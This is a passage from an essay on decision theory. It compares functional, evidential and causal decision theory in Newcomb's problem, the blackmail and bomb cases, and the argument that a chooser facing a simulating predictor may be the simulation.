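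FDT can also disagree with EDT when the predictor does work out her procedure. In a case from Levinstein and Soares, a homeowner fears she has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest blackmailer knows whether she has them and can predict what she will do. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases, when she has no termites and would pay, and when she has termites and would refuse. EDT recommends paying, because among people who get the letter, those who pay have no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because her response affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

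Suppose the blackmailer considers 1,000 homeowners, 100 of whom have termites. If they would all pay, the 900 without termites get letters and pay $1,000 each. If they would all refuse, the 100 with termites get letters and pay nothing. The termites do the same damage in both cases, so a policy of refusing saves the homeowners $900,000 in total.

### When the chooser can see the contents

Suppose both boxes are transparent and the chooser sees that both are full. The predictor put in the million only if it forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing this. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking only the million, because someone whose decision procedure leads to taking both in this situation would probably never have seen the million. A follower of FDT also has no reason to pay the friend behind the box to stay silent, as long as the forecast covers what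 she would do after hearing from him.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds a traveller dying in the desert and will rescue her only if she would pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Many people think she should pay once she is safe, although by then paying gains her nothing. Her decision has the same structure as the one with two full transparent boxes.

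In MacAskill's more extreme counterexample, the left-hand box contains a bomb and taking the right-hand box costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she forecast that the chooser would take the right-hand box, and her method fails once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because someone whose decision procedure returns "left" would almost certainly have found no bomb there. Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, which is a good bet unless the chooser values avoiding such a death at more than $100 trillion trillion.

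Abram Demski, who works on related decision theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that objecting to this advice is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the person facing the bomb can still choose to pay $100 and live. MacAskill seems right about what she should do, even if she would have been wise to accept the policy beforehand.

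These cases also complicate the claim that followers of FDT do better. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether they do better depends on the comparison. Followers of FDT are more likely to find two full boxes, but among people who do, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist would not count the standard Newcomb problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

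### MacAskill's objection about where to draw the line

MacAskill also argues that FDT recommends two-boxing in most of the cases that were supposed to motivate it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. It might know how the chooser behaved in the past, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so she will struggle to leave it behind. Each method could beat chance without anything like working through her reasoning. MacAskill thinks the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method.

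Demski replies that FDT's supporters needn't want to one-box against such weak methods. He adds that even in the Scottish case, the prediction may depend slightly on the chooser's reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with the same fairy tale as she did, and it shaped how they all think about the problem. If her reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too, though probably not by enough to change a forecast about Scots in general. Demski also has some sympathy with MacAskill, and thinks that FDT two-boxes more often than one would like.

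People's intuitions may depend on the predictor's method more than MacAskill suggests. Two-boxing seems much more sensible for the philosophy student whom Cassandra asked only about her studies than for someone whose reasoning Cassandra had examined closely. Yudkowsky's friends also treated a predictor differently from a soda.

MacAskill's discontinuity objection is harder to answer. Suppose some physical condition makes people more likely to one-box and also, by a separate route, puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing, because the choice and the money are merely correlated. Now suppose the condition works through another person, who sees that it will make the chooser one-box and so fills the chooser's box. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one-boxing here, because somebody is making a prediction. He asks why it should matter that the cause works through another person, and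 how much that person would have to understand. If the process gradually became more like a predictor, FDT's advice would have to change at some point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could determine what the chooser should do.

The eye-colour example shows that the presence of a predictor isn't enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing. But Levinstein and Soares invite MacAskill's reading elsewhere, when they discuss a woman whom Death will kill if she and Death end up in the same city. Death looks up her location in an appointment book, knowing nothing about how she reasons. Levinstein and Soares say that if the book is reliable, its contents depend on her decision procedure, whatever method Death uses. Yet the eye-colour predictor is also reliable about blue-eyed people. The best way to reconcile the two examples is to suppose that the book would have listed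 a different city if the woman had decided differently, whereas a blue-eyed person would still have had blue eyes. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't explain how anyone could tell which kind of predictor they face.

Demski points out that every decision theory has places where a tiny change reverses its advice. CDT, for example, can switch when the chooser becomes slightly more confident that her act has some effect. A sudden switch is therefore not in itself an objection to FDT. FDT favours one-boxing by g × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where g is now how much the forecast's probability depends on what her procedure returns. If g increases gradually, the advice changes when g passes 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. The remaining problem is that nobody has given a general method for calculating g.

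### Supposing that the procedure returns something else

Calculating g requires supposing that a fixed procedure gives a different answer to the same question. If F returns one-boxing, then "F returns two-boxing" could not have been true, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7000" could not have been true.

Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises several difficulties with this. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept anything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if F returned two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The resulting probabilities would be incoherent too, because the chooser would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Schwarz also asks what happens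 to F's answers to other questions. If they change as well, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without concluding that everything would follow, and FDT needs only a narrow range of such suppositions. Levinstein and Soares admit that there is no full theory of these suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough. But they say that FDT's advice is clear in the cases they discuss.

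The comparison with an unproved conjecture helps because the chooser doesn't know what F returns until she finishes deliberating. But this kind of uncertainty supports ordinary conditional probabilities, which EDT uses. Demski wrote in 2019 that attempts to build FDT's suppositions from uncertainty about logic had so far produced something closer to EDT. If that were the best available, FDT could lose its reason for treating a gene differently from an interview.

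Schwarz asks why the chooser shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who would two-box here. That supposition isn't impossible, and it gives the expected answer for the interviewer, because a person of that kind would have come across differently on Monday. It is less helpful with the DNA predictor, because a different kind of person might have had different genes. We would need a rule about whether to hold her genes fixed, which FDT's account of dependence was meant to supply.

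MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical process carries out. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the minus sign there means what it means here, the calculator returns the negative of each sum. If it marks positive numbers, the calculator does what ours does. The calculator's physical workings don't determine which description is correct, and MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor and a chooser.

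The example seems less damaging than he suggests, since both displays depend on the same sum under either interpretation. His stronger point is that, with enough freedom to interpret physical states, one could find the chooser's procedure almost anywhere, perhaps in some part of the American economy, and then her choice would seem to affect that too. Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out, but he thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations.

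### From a questionnaire to a full analysis

One way to test these objections is to keep the accuracy at 90% and vary only the source of the forecast. EDT's advice at the moment of choice is then the same for every source, and so is CDT's, as long as the chooser knows nothing that screens off her choice. For each source, the table gives FDT's likely advice and the value, under CDT, to an adult chooser of binding herself to one-boxing before the predictor consults that source.

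| Source of the forecast | Value of committing | FDT's likely advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gene that correlates with one-boxing | −$1,000 | Two boxes |
| A questionnaire about films and food | −$1,000 | Two boxes |
| A questionnaire that asks what she would do | $799,000 | One box, if she thinks it through and answers honestly |
| The answers of other people who reason exactly as she does | −$1,000 | One box |
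| An analysis of her reasoning, based on an interview | $799,000 | One box |
| An analysis of her reasoning, based on her DNA and childhood | −$1,000 | One box |

The two questionnaires suggest that where FDT draws the line depends little on how sophisticated the predictor is. A clerk who checks a single answer could administer either one. If the chooser works through Newcomb's problem before answering, she has done the relevant reasoning herself, and the clerk only has to copy down the result. This is a reasonable answer to MacAskill's question about how much the predictor must understand. But it assumes that answering a hypothetical question on Monday and choosing on Friday count as the same problem for her procedure, which is what Schwarz said FDT leaves unclear.

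The table also shows that commitment and dependence are separate arguments. They give the same result for the interview but different results for the analysis based on her DNA and childhood. Nothing she signs as an adult can influence that evidence, so committing has no value under CDT. But if the predictor used the evidence to work out how she would eventually reason, FDT still recommends one-boxing.

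They also disagree when the predictor studies only people who reason as she does. Schwarz's Procreation case is a strange example. Someone knows that having children would make her miserable, and believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist and be miserable. Under FDT she should therefore have children, although followers of CDT in her position would have much better lives. One of Schwarz's readers replied that the story becomes inconsistent if each generation's choice guarantees the next one's. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father's choice was likely to match hers.

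A chooser who can't tell where a predictor belongs in the table could assign probabilities. Let c be her credence that the forecast depends on her procedure as strongly as its accuracy suggests, and suppose that otherwise it doesn't depend on it at all. FDT then favours one-boxing if

c × 0.8 × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or if c is greater than one in 800. Few people could be that sure that their taste in films is unrelated to how they reason. A follower of FDT would therefore one-box against many ordinary predictors, which weakens MacAskill's claim that she would usually two-box. It also brings her closer to EDT, since she would two-box only when nearly certain that the forecast was a mere correlation. And if MacAskill is right that there may be no fact about whether two processes follow the same procedure, it is unclear what this credence would be about.

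FDT's case for one-boxing is strongest when the predictor has followed the chooser's reasoning from premises to conclusion, because it is then natural to say that a different conclusion would have produced a different forecast. A causal theorist will answer that the forecast would have been wrong. At 90% accuracy, an interviewer might manage such an analysis with a page of notes. As the accuracy approaches 100%, the notes would have to include more and more of the steps in her thinking, and the analysis becomes harder to distinguish from a copy of her.

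## A predictor who runs an accurate simulation of you

Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser instead of relying on notes. It scans her brain and body in great detail and runs a simulation of her on a fast computer, where the simulated chooser deliberates in a simulated room with two simulated boxes. If the simulated chooser takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the real opaque box. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. The real chooser makes her choice afterwards.

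A chooser who knows all this has a reason to one-box that CDT can accept. For all she can tell, she is the simulated participant. If so, the predictor hasn't filled the real box yet, and her choice will determine whether it does, by ordinary causation running forwards in time. The argument has five premises:

1. The forecast comes from a detailed simulation of the chooser, and she knows this.
2. The simulated participant has experiences like hers.
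3. Nothing in those experiences tells her whether she is the real or the simulated participant.
4. She therefore gives real credence to being the simulated one.
5. If she is the simulated one, she still wants the real participant to get the money.

The fifth premise is open to dispute, since a simulated participant will never spend the money, but suppose for now that it holds.

### How the argument arose

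Lewis came close to this argument in his 1979 paper on the prisoner's dilemma. He called simulation the best example of a process that could predict his choice. Someone could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see whether it took its thousand. An atom-for-atom duplicate would work well. But he didn't ask how he could know that he wasn't the replica. Neal finds this omission strange, and says that others who wrote about prediction by simulation missed the question too.

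Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says that he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the idea independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp, a patronising counsellor and some hidden candy bars. She counts the letters in the names and gets an odd number, so she takes one box. To predict this, the predictor has to know about the camp. She could have let any other memory decide, so the predictor also has to be able to predict everything else about her. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science that are as hard as any in their class. He concludes that a predictor who can do it is running a copy of her.

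Neal's 2006 argument began with a general warning that people accept a thought experiment's fantastic assumption and then keep reasoning from everyday beliefs that the assumption undermines. His main example is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows a program by hand and produces good Chinese without understanding any. Neal objects that nobody could run such a program by hand, since a computer is at least a billion times faster, so we can't rely on our sense of what an ordinary person would notice. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, people accept an almost infallible predictor but remain certain that they are flesh and blood.

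In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. Neal's 2026 preprint gives the detailed calculations.

### The payoffs for two choosers

Only the real participant receives any money. The table, adapted from Neal, shows how much she gets, depending on who the chooser is and what the other participant does:

| | Chooser is real, simulation took one box | Chooser is real, simulation took both | Chooser is simulated, real participant takes one box | Chooser is simulated, real participant takes both |
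| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Chooser takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates any longer. Two-boxing is better if the chooser is real, and one-boxing is better if she is simulated. As Cooper and colleagues also point out, a simulated chooser's act affects only whether the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth a million dollars more to her. With a credence of 1/2 in being each participant, CDT gives

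U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The accuracy R does not appear because the causal effect of her choice is the same whatever the other participant does, so she doesn't need a probability for the other's choice either. If she thinks the other's two options are equally likely, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. The blog post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who hadn't seen the earlier versions, sets up the calculation this way.

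EDT does use R, which is now the probability that the two participants choose alike. If they choose differently, the real one gets $1,001,000 when she is the two-boxer and nothing when she is the one-boxer, which averages $500,500. So

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

V(both boxes) = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

and EDT favours one-boxing by R × $999,000. At R = 0.9999 this is about $998,900, twice CDT's figure. Neal explains that CDT counts only what this chooser's own act brings about. Two choosers are in this position, and if both one-box rather than two-box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. EDT credits her act with some of the other's contribution too, because her one-boxing is evidence that the other one-boxes. At R = 0.5 it is no such evidence, and the two theories give the same figure.

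EDT therefore recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above zero. This result, like the finding that CDT's advice does not depend on R, assumes that the predictor always fills the box as the simulation indicates. Neal mentions a different source of error, in which the simulation is perfect but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant gets it right 70% of the time, a simulated chooser who takes one box raises the chance of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7. That increase is worth $400,000 rather than $1,000,000, and CDT's margin for one-boxing falls to $199,500. If R is now the assistant's accuracy, the margin is ½ × [(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000], so CDT recommends one-boxing when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT's in the standard problem.

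*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same doubt to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone it expects would have paid after tails. CDT normally advises against paying, because the coin has already landed when the predictor asks. But suppose the predictor runs a simulation only after heads. Under CDT, someone who gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real person after tails should then pay, since the expected gain is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100, or $499,950.

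### Whether good prediction takes a simulation

Neal's first premise is that a predictor with an accuracy of about 0.9999 has to be simulating people's thoughts. Statistics about other people aren't enough, because a sufficiently detailed description of one person's brain matches nobody the predictor has met before. The detail matters because a choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or on whether the participant's pencil breaks halfway through a calculation.

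Even a small share of such people limits a predictor's accuracy. If it had to guess for one participant in a hundred, its accuracy could not exceed 99.5%. To reach 99.99%, it could guess for at most one in 5,000. A much larger share of people probably waver over Newcomb's problem, so Neal's claim is plausible for participants from the general public.

Some of Aaronson's readers were less convinced. One, called Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the chooser could let any feeling or memory decide it. Another reader doubted that people can base a choice on just anything, since their powers of thought are limited. Aaronson then made a weaker claim, that the predictor must create another instance of the chooser at least while she is thinking about whatever is relevant to the boxes.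 This is enough for the argument, which only requires her to be unsure whether she is the simulation while she makes up her mind.

A predictor might also be able to tell where a person's deliberation will end without following it, just as anyone can see that the sum of a thousand even numbers is even without adding them up. Neal argued in 2006 that anyone who wants the problem taken seriously should give at least a hint of how such a method would work. Nobody seems to have done so for people who waver. It is easy for philosophers with settled opinions, since a predictor could look up their publications. But they know what they have published, and that knowledge screens off their choice from the forecast almost completely.

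Wolfgang also noticed that the argument might defeat itself. If it became famous, the predictor could check whether a chooser accepted it and, if she did, fill her box without simulating her. She would then certainly be real, and would do better to take both boxes. Aaronson's joking reply, that a predictor can't rest on its laurels, suggests an answer. If people who accept the argument start taking both boxes, their opinion no longer predicts their choice, and the predictor has to go back to simulating them. Still, a chooser who suspects a shortcut has less reason to doubt that she is real. The calculation above applies if she knows that the predictor simulates everyone, or can infer it from a record that nothing else would explain.

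A mediocre record doesn't support that inference. Aaronson wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It used only crude patterns in the earlier presses, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time.

### Whether physics allows it

Quantum physics makes a perfect copy of a human being impossible. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. In a world of classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in a sealed room and calculate what would happen next, but quantum physics doesn't allow this.

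This matters for prediction only if people's choices depend on such fine detail. Aaronson thinks there is overwhelming evidence that the brain stores and processes information classically on the scale that interests neuroscientists. But it might also amplify microscopic events. A single photon could shift a few molecules near an ion channel in one neuron, causing that neuron to fire and others after it, until the person decides differently. Aaronson regards it as an open question whether this happens, and whether it would take seconds, hours or days. If it takes days, a predictor who scans someone just before an hour's deliberation loses very little accuracy.

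Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the participant, but that for some participants this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. The predictor would also have to simulate the deliberation room, seal off the real room from the outside world, and finish the simulation before the real participant began to think. He suggests that if the computer were too slow, the predictor could delay her by putting her in a strong gravitational field.

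These limits reduce the predictor's accuracy, but they don't defeat the argument, because CDT's calculation doesn't depend on how often the simulated and real participants agree. It requires a simulated participant who can't tell that she is simulated, but she doesn't have to be an exact copy. If small errors meant that she matched the real participant's choice only 80% of the time, the real participant would have just as much reason to doubt that she is real, and CDT would still favour one-boxing by $499,500. To defeat the argument, physics would have to rule out all simulations with experiences like a human being's, which the no-cloning theorem doesn't do.

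A predictor could copy a computer program exactly, so the physical difficulty disappears if the chooser is a program. Neal thinks such a chooser may need separate treatment, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

### Whether the simulation has experiences

Both of Neal's papers assume functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and what it does, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed enough simulation of a person thinks and feels as she does.

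Someone who rejects functionalism may think that the simulation is a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. She knows that she has experiences, so she concludes that she is real. Two-boxing then dominates again, and CDT recommends it. Neal accepts this, and would treat a forecast from a zombie simulation like a forecast based on categories.

The zombie goes through the same reasoning, reports that it is conscious, and takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the real box empty and the chooser gets $1,000, while a functionalist who follows CDT gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can say that each of them chose correctly given her beliefs, but it is strange that their payoffs differ by $999,000 only because they disagree about whether the simulation is conscious. FDT avoids this result because the simulation carries out the chooser's decision procedure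 whether or not it is conscious, so FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases.

Even if the chooser isn't fully convinced of functionalism but takes it seriously, she can't rule out being the simulation. A modest chance of that is enough to justify one-boxing when the stakes are a million dollars against a thousand.

### Trying to find out

If the simulation does have experiences, the chooser might look for a sign of whether she is the real person or the simulation. Aaronson imagines her pinching herself to prove that she is real, while her double does the same and feels the same pinch. She could also try to recall details that a simulation might lack, such as the plot of a film she saw years ago. But a simulated chooser would only need to believe she remembered it.

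In a cruder simulation, the simulated person might never wonder whether she was real. Anyone who did wonder would then know that she was the real participant. But if the argument works, wondering affects what people choose, so a predictor who leaves it out of the simulation will make mistakes about people who wonder.

Since the predictor runs one simulation of each participant, there are always two people in the chooser's position, and Neal gives her a probability of 1/2 of being the real one and 1/2 of being the simulated one. He also assumes that neither her choice nor anything else she knows is evidence about which one she is. Her memories of a flesh-and-blood life don't show that she is the real participant, because the simulated participant would remember the same life.

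Neal raises, but sets aside, the worry that if the chooser could be a simulation, the whole story might be simulated, with no real participant and no money. That would make the problem less exciting, but it shouldn't change her choice, because nothing she did would affect anyone's winnings. If she gives this possibility a probability of 40% and divides the rest equally between being the simulation and being the real participant, CDT still favours one-boxing, by 0.3 × $1,000,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $299,700.

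If the predictor tells the participant that she is real, and she has good reason to believe it, CDT recommends two-boxing, as in the standard problem. But an accurate predictor is hard to believe on this point. If it tells only real participants, a simulated follower of CDT hears nothing and takes one box, while the real one hears the announcement, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The prediction is then wrong, as it will be for every participant who reasons this way. To avoid this mistake, the predictor has to make the same announcement in the simulation, where it is false. A participant who understands this has no reason to believe the announcement. One who trusts it will take both boxes in the simulation and in reality, and leave with $1,000.

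An old argument for two-boxing imagines a friend behind the box who hopes the chooser will take both. Neal argued in 2006 that this argument loses its force because the friend may not exist if the chooser is simulated, and if he does exist and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box. The second claim seems right only if the predictor simulated the friend as well, so that, like her, he can't tell whether he is real. If the predictor left him out of the simulation, he can infer from his own existence that he and the chooser are both real. The predictor has then already made its forecast, and he should hope that she takes both boxes.

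### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, one reader objected that CDT by definition rules out a choice affecting an earlier prediction, so a theory that one-boxes for this reason is no longer CDT. The post's author replied that the simulated participant chooses first, the predictor then fills the real box accordingly, and the real participant chooses last. The simulated choice affects the contents and the real one doesn't, as CDT requires. The chooser doesn't know which of the two choices she is making.

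People often have to act without knowing whether they are too late. A referee might send a letter about a job applicant without knowing whether the committee has already met. CDT tells her to weight the good a timely letter would do by the probability that hers will arrive in time. Nobody thinks this involves backward causation, so the objection fails as a point about CDT.

A better objection is that this changes the problem. The chooser in Newcomb's problem is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If she might be acting before then, she faces a different problem, and pointing out that CDT one-boxes there seems to avoid the original one.

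Neal is willing to accept this definition. But he says that if the chooser must know that she is real, no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is possible, because such prediction requires simulation. If simulations are allowed, the problem is possible and CDT recommends one-boxing. He concludes that in either case, the appeal of one-boxing when R is close to 1 does not support EDT over CDT.

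This depends on Neal's claim that there is no other way to predict people so well. He also dismisses impossible cases rather quickly. An evidential theorist can stipulate a chooser who is correctly certain that she is real, and ask what she should do against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999. Decision theories should have an answer even if nobody could ever be in her position, and CDT's answer is still to take both boxes. Neal can fairly say that our intuitions about such a case are weak evidence, because it is so hard to imagine how the predictor could work. But the evidential theorist doesn't need near-perfect accuracy, since EDT and CDT already disagree at 0.6.

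The argument probably doesn't explain why people one-box, either. Hardly any of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in the 1970s can have wondered whether they were simulations. If Neal and Aaronson are right, those who chose one box because the predictor was almost never wrong may still have made the choice that CDT recommends, even though the simulation argument hadn't occurred to them.

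## A simulated chooser who cares only about itself

CDT recommends one-boxing against an accurate simulation only if a simulated chooser wants the real participant to get the money. She might not, because the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses, before she can spend any of it.

Neal considers a chooser who wants the money if she is real but, if she is simulated, doesn't care what the real participant finds in the boxes. The simulation ends whichever choice she makes, so she can't improve her own fate. Her utility is self-centred, which means that it counts only what happens to the very individual who is choosing. The payoffs that matter to her are:

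| | Chooser is real, simulation took one box | Chooser is real, simulation took both | Chooser is simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | Nothing |
| Chooser takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better if she is real, and the choice is a matter of indifference to her if she is simulated. She should therefore decide as if she were certain of being real. With a credence of 1/2 in being each participant, CDT gives

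U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $0 = −$500

and EDT gives

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1/2 × [(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000]

CDT recommends two-boxing again. EDT recommends one-boxing if R is above 0.5005, as in the standard problem. At R = 0.9999, the expected payoff under EDT is $499,400 higher for one-boxing than for two-boxing. FDT also recommends one-boxing, because the two participants still carry out the same procedure.

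A self-centred follower of CDT takes both boxes in the simulation and again in the real room, and leaves with $1,000. If the simulated chooser had cared about the real one, and the real one had reasoned in the same way, she would have left the real room with $1,000,000. Only the real chooser, who is just as selfish, is worse off because of the simulated one's indifference.

### How much concern is enough

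Neal works out the advice for a chooser with full concern for the real participant and for one with none. The cases in between follow from the same payoffs. Let s be the chooser's credence that she is simulated. Let c be the weight she gives, if she is simulated, to a dollar for the real participant, where a dollar of her own has a weight of 1 if she is real. CDT then recommends one-boxing if

s × c × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

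At s = 1/2, c only has to exceed 0.001, which means she has to care more about the real participant getting $1,000 than about getting $1 herself.

Concern also lowers the accuracy that EDT requires. With a prize M and a visible sum K, and s = 1/2, EDT recommends one-boxing if

R > 1/2 − (c × M − K) ÷ (2 × (M − c × K))

At the usual stakes this gives:

| Concern for the real participant (c) | CDT's margin for one-boxing | Accuracy above which EDT one-boxes |
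| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −$500 | 0.5005 |
| 0.001 | $0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | $4,500 | 0.4955 |
| 0.1 | $49,500 | 0.4505 |
| 0.5 | $249,500 | 0.2504 |
| 1 | $499,500 | 0 |

So little concern is enough for CDT because the prize is a thousand times the visible sum. With a smaller prize, or a smaller credence in being simulated, the chooser has to care more:

| Prize | Concern needed at s = 1/2 | Concern needed at s = 1/10 |
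| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 9 |

If the figure is 1 or more, CDT recommends one-boxing only to someone who cares more about the real participant's money than about her own. Neal's careless assistant, who fills the box correctly 70% of the time, also raises the requirement. At the usual stakes and s = 1/2, it rises from 0.001 to 0.0025.

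Neal's version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same threshold. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1 million to the other, and each can replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Neal assumes that neither cares about the other. He adds that Alice could realistically have some wish for Sue to get her million, and that under CDT she should still take the $1,000 if she wanted that more. This is the case when c is below 0.001. Many people would give up $1,000 to get a friend $1 million, so at these stakes two friends would often face no dilemma.

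### A simulation with money of its own

In a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the post's author imagines a simulated chooser who finds the boxes full of static just before the simulation ends. But a predictor could let the simulation continue. The simulated chooser might then expect to spend simulated money in a simulated city and to enjoy it as much as the real participant would enjoy real money.

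Whether this gives her a selfish reason to one-box depends on how the predictor fills the simulated opaque box. It can't use a forecast of her choice, since it is running the simulation to make that forecast. If it tosses a coin before she chooses, she gains $1,000 by two-boxing whether she is real or simulated, so CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 instead of $500. EDT's threshold rises from 0.5005 to 0.501, because a simulated chooser's act is no evidence about the coin. If she also cares somewhat about the real participant, CDT recommends one-boxing only when c is above 0.002, since one-boxing now costs her $1,000 in both cases.

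The program could instead leave the simulated box undetermined until she acts, and put in a million only if she takes one box. If she is simulated, one-boxing then brings about her own simulated million. CDT recommends it by

1/2 × $999,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,000

even if she is completely self-centred. For this to work, she must know that a simulated box would behave in this way.

The blog post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes another problem in which simulated copies receive payoffs, and each agent wants only the money she herself receives. An original who chooses "sim" gets 1 and creates simulated copies, which make the same choice and get 0.2 each. An original who chooses "not sim" gets 0.9 and creates no copies. Someone certain of being the original would choose "sim". But if "sim" creates one copy, and a chooser who picks it is equally likely to be the original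 or the copy, her expected payoff under EDT is 0.6, so EDT recommends "not sim". Here, a completely selfish chooser has a reason to consider that she might be a simulation, because being a copy would change her own payoff.

### Three kinds of selfishness

If the real participant counts as someone else, the standard problem's rule that only the chooser's own money matters sets c to zero, however kind people usually are. But a simulated chooser might regard the real participant's money as her own. Three people who all want money only for themselves could disagree about this:

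| What she wants | Whether the real participant's million counts for her if she is simulated | CDT's advice at s = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money for herself and her copies, including her original | Yes | One box |
| Money for the person she will become | Only if the real participant carries on her life | Depends on her view of personal identity |
| Money for this very individual and nobody else | No | Both boxes |

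EDT recommends one-boxing to all three if R is above 0.5005.

The third chooser can still plan ahead, since the same individual may be there tomorrow to spend the money. But she doesn't accept a copy or an original as a substitute for herself, however similar it is. The second chooser might accept one if it preserved enough of her mental life.

A chooser who isn't selfish can avoid the question. When Neal first published the simulation argument in 2006, he supposed that the simulated chooser sympathises with the real one or that she meant to give the money to a worthy charity. In the charity case, a million dollars does as much good whether she hands it over herself or causes somebody else to, so she should one-box whether she is real or simulated. She values the charity's gain fully either way, so c equals 1.

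Cooper and colleagues get a similar result by defining utility over the final outcomes of a problem, so the real chooser and a simulated one rank those outcomes in the same way. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora each want only a short prison sentence for themselves. They suggest that Dorothea might think she is a simulation of herself in Theodora's reasoning, but she would still choose what is best for the real Dorothea. Their self-interested agents are therefore like the first person in the table. Self-centred utility would require a different model, in which the value of an outcome also depended on which participant the chooser was.

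Aaronson asks us to imagine the real and simulated choosers as "tethered together" and sharing common interests. Having the same thoughts doesn't guarantee common interests. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but support different countries if they live in different places. Selfish copies can likewise agree on "everything to me!" and still want the money to go to different people. Aaronson is therefore making a further assumption about what the chooser wants, since an accurate simulation of a self-centred person wouldn't share that person's interests.

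### Whether indifference to the real participant is coherent

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated chooser not to sympathise with the real participant, because their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulated chooser is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. It would require caring about "me" separately from caring about people who closely resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so Neal thinks it would also imply not caring about my future self. Since all the effects of a decision lie in the future, an egoist of this kind would have no selfish reason to prefer either choice.

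Armstrong accepts part of this, saying that even a selfish agent has to value a sufficiently close future version of herself, or she can't be said to make decisions at all. But this doesn't show that she has to value a copy. Neal's argument assumes that resemblance is what connects her to her future self, and most people's concern for themselves doesn't seem to work that way. For example, a woman of forty may be more like her identical twin than like herself at eighty, but she still saves for her own retirement rather than her twin's.

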